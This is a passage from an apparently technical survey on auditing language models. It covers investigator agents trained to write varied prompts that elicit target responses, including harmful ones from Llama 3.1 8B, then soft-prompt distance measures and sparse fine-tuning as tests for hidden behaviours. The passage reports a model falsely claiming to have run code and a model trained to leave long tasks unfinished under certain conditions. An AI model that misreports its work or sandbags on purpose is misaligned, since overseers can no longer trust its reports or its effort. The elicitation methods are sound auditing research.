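Restarts add little coverage if every run falls back on the same trick. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, address this by training a language model, the investigator, to write varied prompts that lead a target model to a given response. The investigator learns once from many examples and can then write prompts for new targets without starting a search from scratch. In their main method, the training goes as follows:

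1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, and train the investigator to work backwards from a response to the prompt.
2. Let the investigator write several prompts for each desired response. Train it to prefer those that make the response more probable.
3. Train further investigators in the same way, but penalise each for writing prompts that the earlier ones would have written.

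In the third step, the reward for a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$ is

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)-\lambda\log P_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y)$$

The first term is high if the prompt works. The second lowers the reward if the earlier investigators were likely to write that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, some investigators learned mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired text. Once that trick was penalised, later investigators began their prompts with a list of topics or a summary, or wrote a passage that the desired text would naturally continue.

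On 50 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 25 prompts for each, the investigator from the second step succeeded 98% of the time. The three later investigators succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. A mixture of all four also succeeded 98% of the time, and its entropy (a measure of how varied the prompts are) was 2.08, compared with 0.30 for the first investigator alone. The added variety therefore did not lower the success rate, at least on a model this easy to break.

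The effect on coverage is less clear. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tried to make the model endorse common misconceptions, such as that the colour red angers bulls. Each of three investigators succeeded on 84% to 85% of 3,600 targets with 25 prompts per target, and the three together succeeded on 93%. Together they had 75 prompts per target, so giving a single investigator more attempts would probably have produced part of the improvement. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on fewer than 1% of targets. They all failed on 7%, so some targets were hard for every investigator despite their different strategies.

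The Good–Turing estimate doesn't apply to a series of investigators trained like this, because each one learns to avoid what the earlier ones did. An auditor who wants the estimate has to calculate it from independent runs of one fixed procedure.

These investigators also need to be told which response or behaviour to aim for, so a varied set of prompts can still leave out behaviours nobody thought of. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report a broader effort that automatically elicited over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. They also say that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after widespread use. To estimate how many patterns the search missed, one would need to know how many turned up only once, as well as the total found.

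### Measuring how far away a behaviour is

A search that either succeeds or fails gives no indication of how close it came. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a graded measure, the number of vectors in the shortest soft prompt that elicits a behaviour. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is easy to reach, and if it takes hundreds, the behaviour is distant. Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss, or average prediction error, of model $M$ on task data $D$ with a trained soft prompt of $n$ vectors. For a chosen threshold $T$, the conditional distance is

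$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}$$

Many tasks have no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly uses a second measure, the length at which one more vector no longer helps much. The printed formula for this "conditional saturation" has a sign error. It looks for the first $n$ at which $L(M,D,n+1)-L(M,D,n)$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$. But when an extra vector lowers the loss, that difference is negative, so the condition holds immediately, however large the improvement. The formula should be

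$$S(M,D)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Nordby's simplest test was to make small Pythia models repeat a fixed string indefinitely. The strings were one, five and nine tokens long, and the longest was "the great and terrible meowster jones". These are the losses for the smallest and largest models:

| Model and soft prompt | 1-token string | 5-token string | 9-token string |
|---|---|---|---|
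| 70 million weights, no soft prompt | 19.1 | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| 1 vector | 1.81 | 5.22 | 6.42 |
| 4 vectors | 0.0004 | 1.69 | 2.37 |
| 16 vectors | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 64 vectors | 0 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| 410 million weights, no soft prompt | 19.8 | 17.3 | 15.46 |
| 1 vector | 0.158 | 2.24 | 2.82 |
| 4 vectors | 0.0003 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| 16 vectors | 0 | 1.40 | 0.557 |
| 64 vectors | 0 | 0.0236 | 0.0023 |

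With a threshold of 0.01, four vectors are enough for the one-token string and 64 for the nine-token string. The five-token string doesn't reach the threshold on either model, even with 64 vectors, so it appears to be further away than the nine-token string. Nordby attributes this to unstable training, with visible jumps and setbacks in the loss, and thinks better settings and more computing power would very likely have removed the anomaly.

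#### What a failed training run does to the estimate

$C$ is defined by the lowest loss that a soft prompt of length $n$ can achieve, but an experimenter sees only the loss that a particular run achieved, which can be higher than that minimum but never lower. If a run with 16 vectors misses the threshold, a better set of 16 vectors may still exist. If one does, the experimenter moves on to longer prompts than she needed, and the failed optimisation makes the behaviour look more distant than it is.

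If the auditor trains several soft prompts of each length and uses the lowest loss for each, more restarts can lower the measured distance but can't raise it, and the result is always an upper limit on the true distance. The one reservation is that choosing the lowest loss introduces selection bias, so she should measure a borderline winner again on fresh data.

Saturation doesn't have this property. In a test where a model with 160 million weights had to find paths across a small board, the loss was 0.593 with 16 vectors and 0.611 with 64, so saturation seems to occur at 16 among the lengths tested. Nordby suspects that the longer prompts needed more training. If so, the failed optimisation made the behaviour look closer than it is, and another run with 64 vectors could raise the estimate.

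Nordby's tables give a single loss for each combination of model, task and length, with no repeated runs and no measure of spread, so we cannot tell which of the smaller differences would reappear if the search were restarted. Nordby names limited computing power as the main obstacle and says that, for most tasks, training could not continue until the loss stopped falling.

The paper argues that a model can't hide its abilities from a soft prompt, because the prompt is trained by the same kind of gradient descent that trained the model. The repetition results are a good reason for caution about that argument, because the method had trouble getting these small models to repeat five tokens even though nobody suspects them of hiding anything.

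A short distance is ambiguous too. Nordby calls a behaviour "natural" to the model if one vector is enough to elicit it, but one vector was also enough to elicit Chen and colleagues' random strings. As with a successful prompt, the auditor needs to make the same measurement on a control model.

#### Changing a few weights instead

Kane and colleagues measure something similar by fine-tuning the model on examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small, randomly chosen subset of the trainable parameters change. They then divide the strength of the resulting behaviour by the strength it reaches when all of them can change. A behaviour that the model already has should need fewer changes to appear.

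They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it had not. With 5% of the numbers trainable, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, so the method is a useful complement to a failed prompt search.

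The method has to be repeated with different fractions of the weights trainable, because the separation between models with and without the behaviour disappears if too few or too many weights can change. Kane and colleagues also say that they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method can also miss a behaviour that is present. One of their models had been trained to leave long tasks unfinished under certain conditions, but with 5% of its weights trainable it had difficulty learning that behaviour from examples, just as the models without it did.
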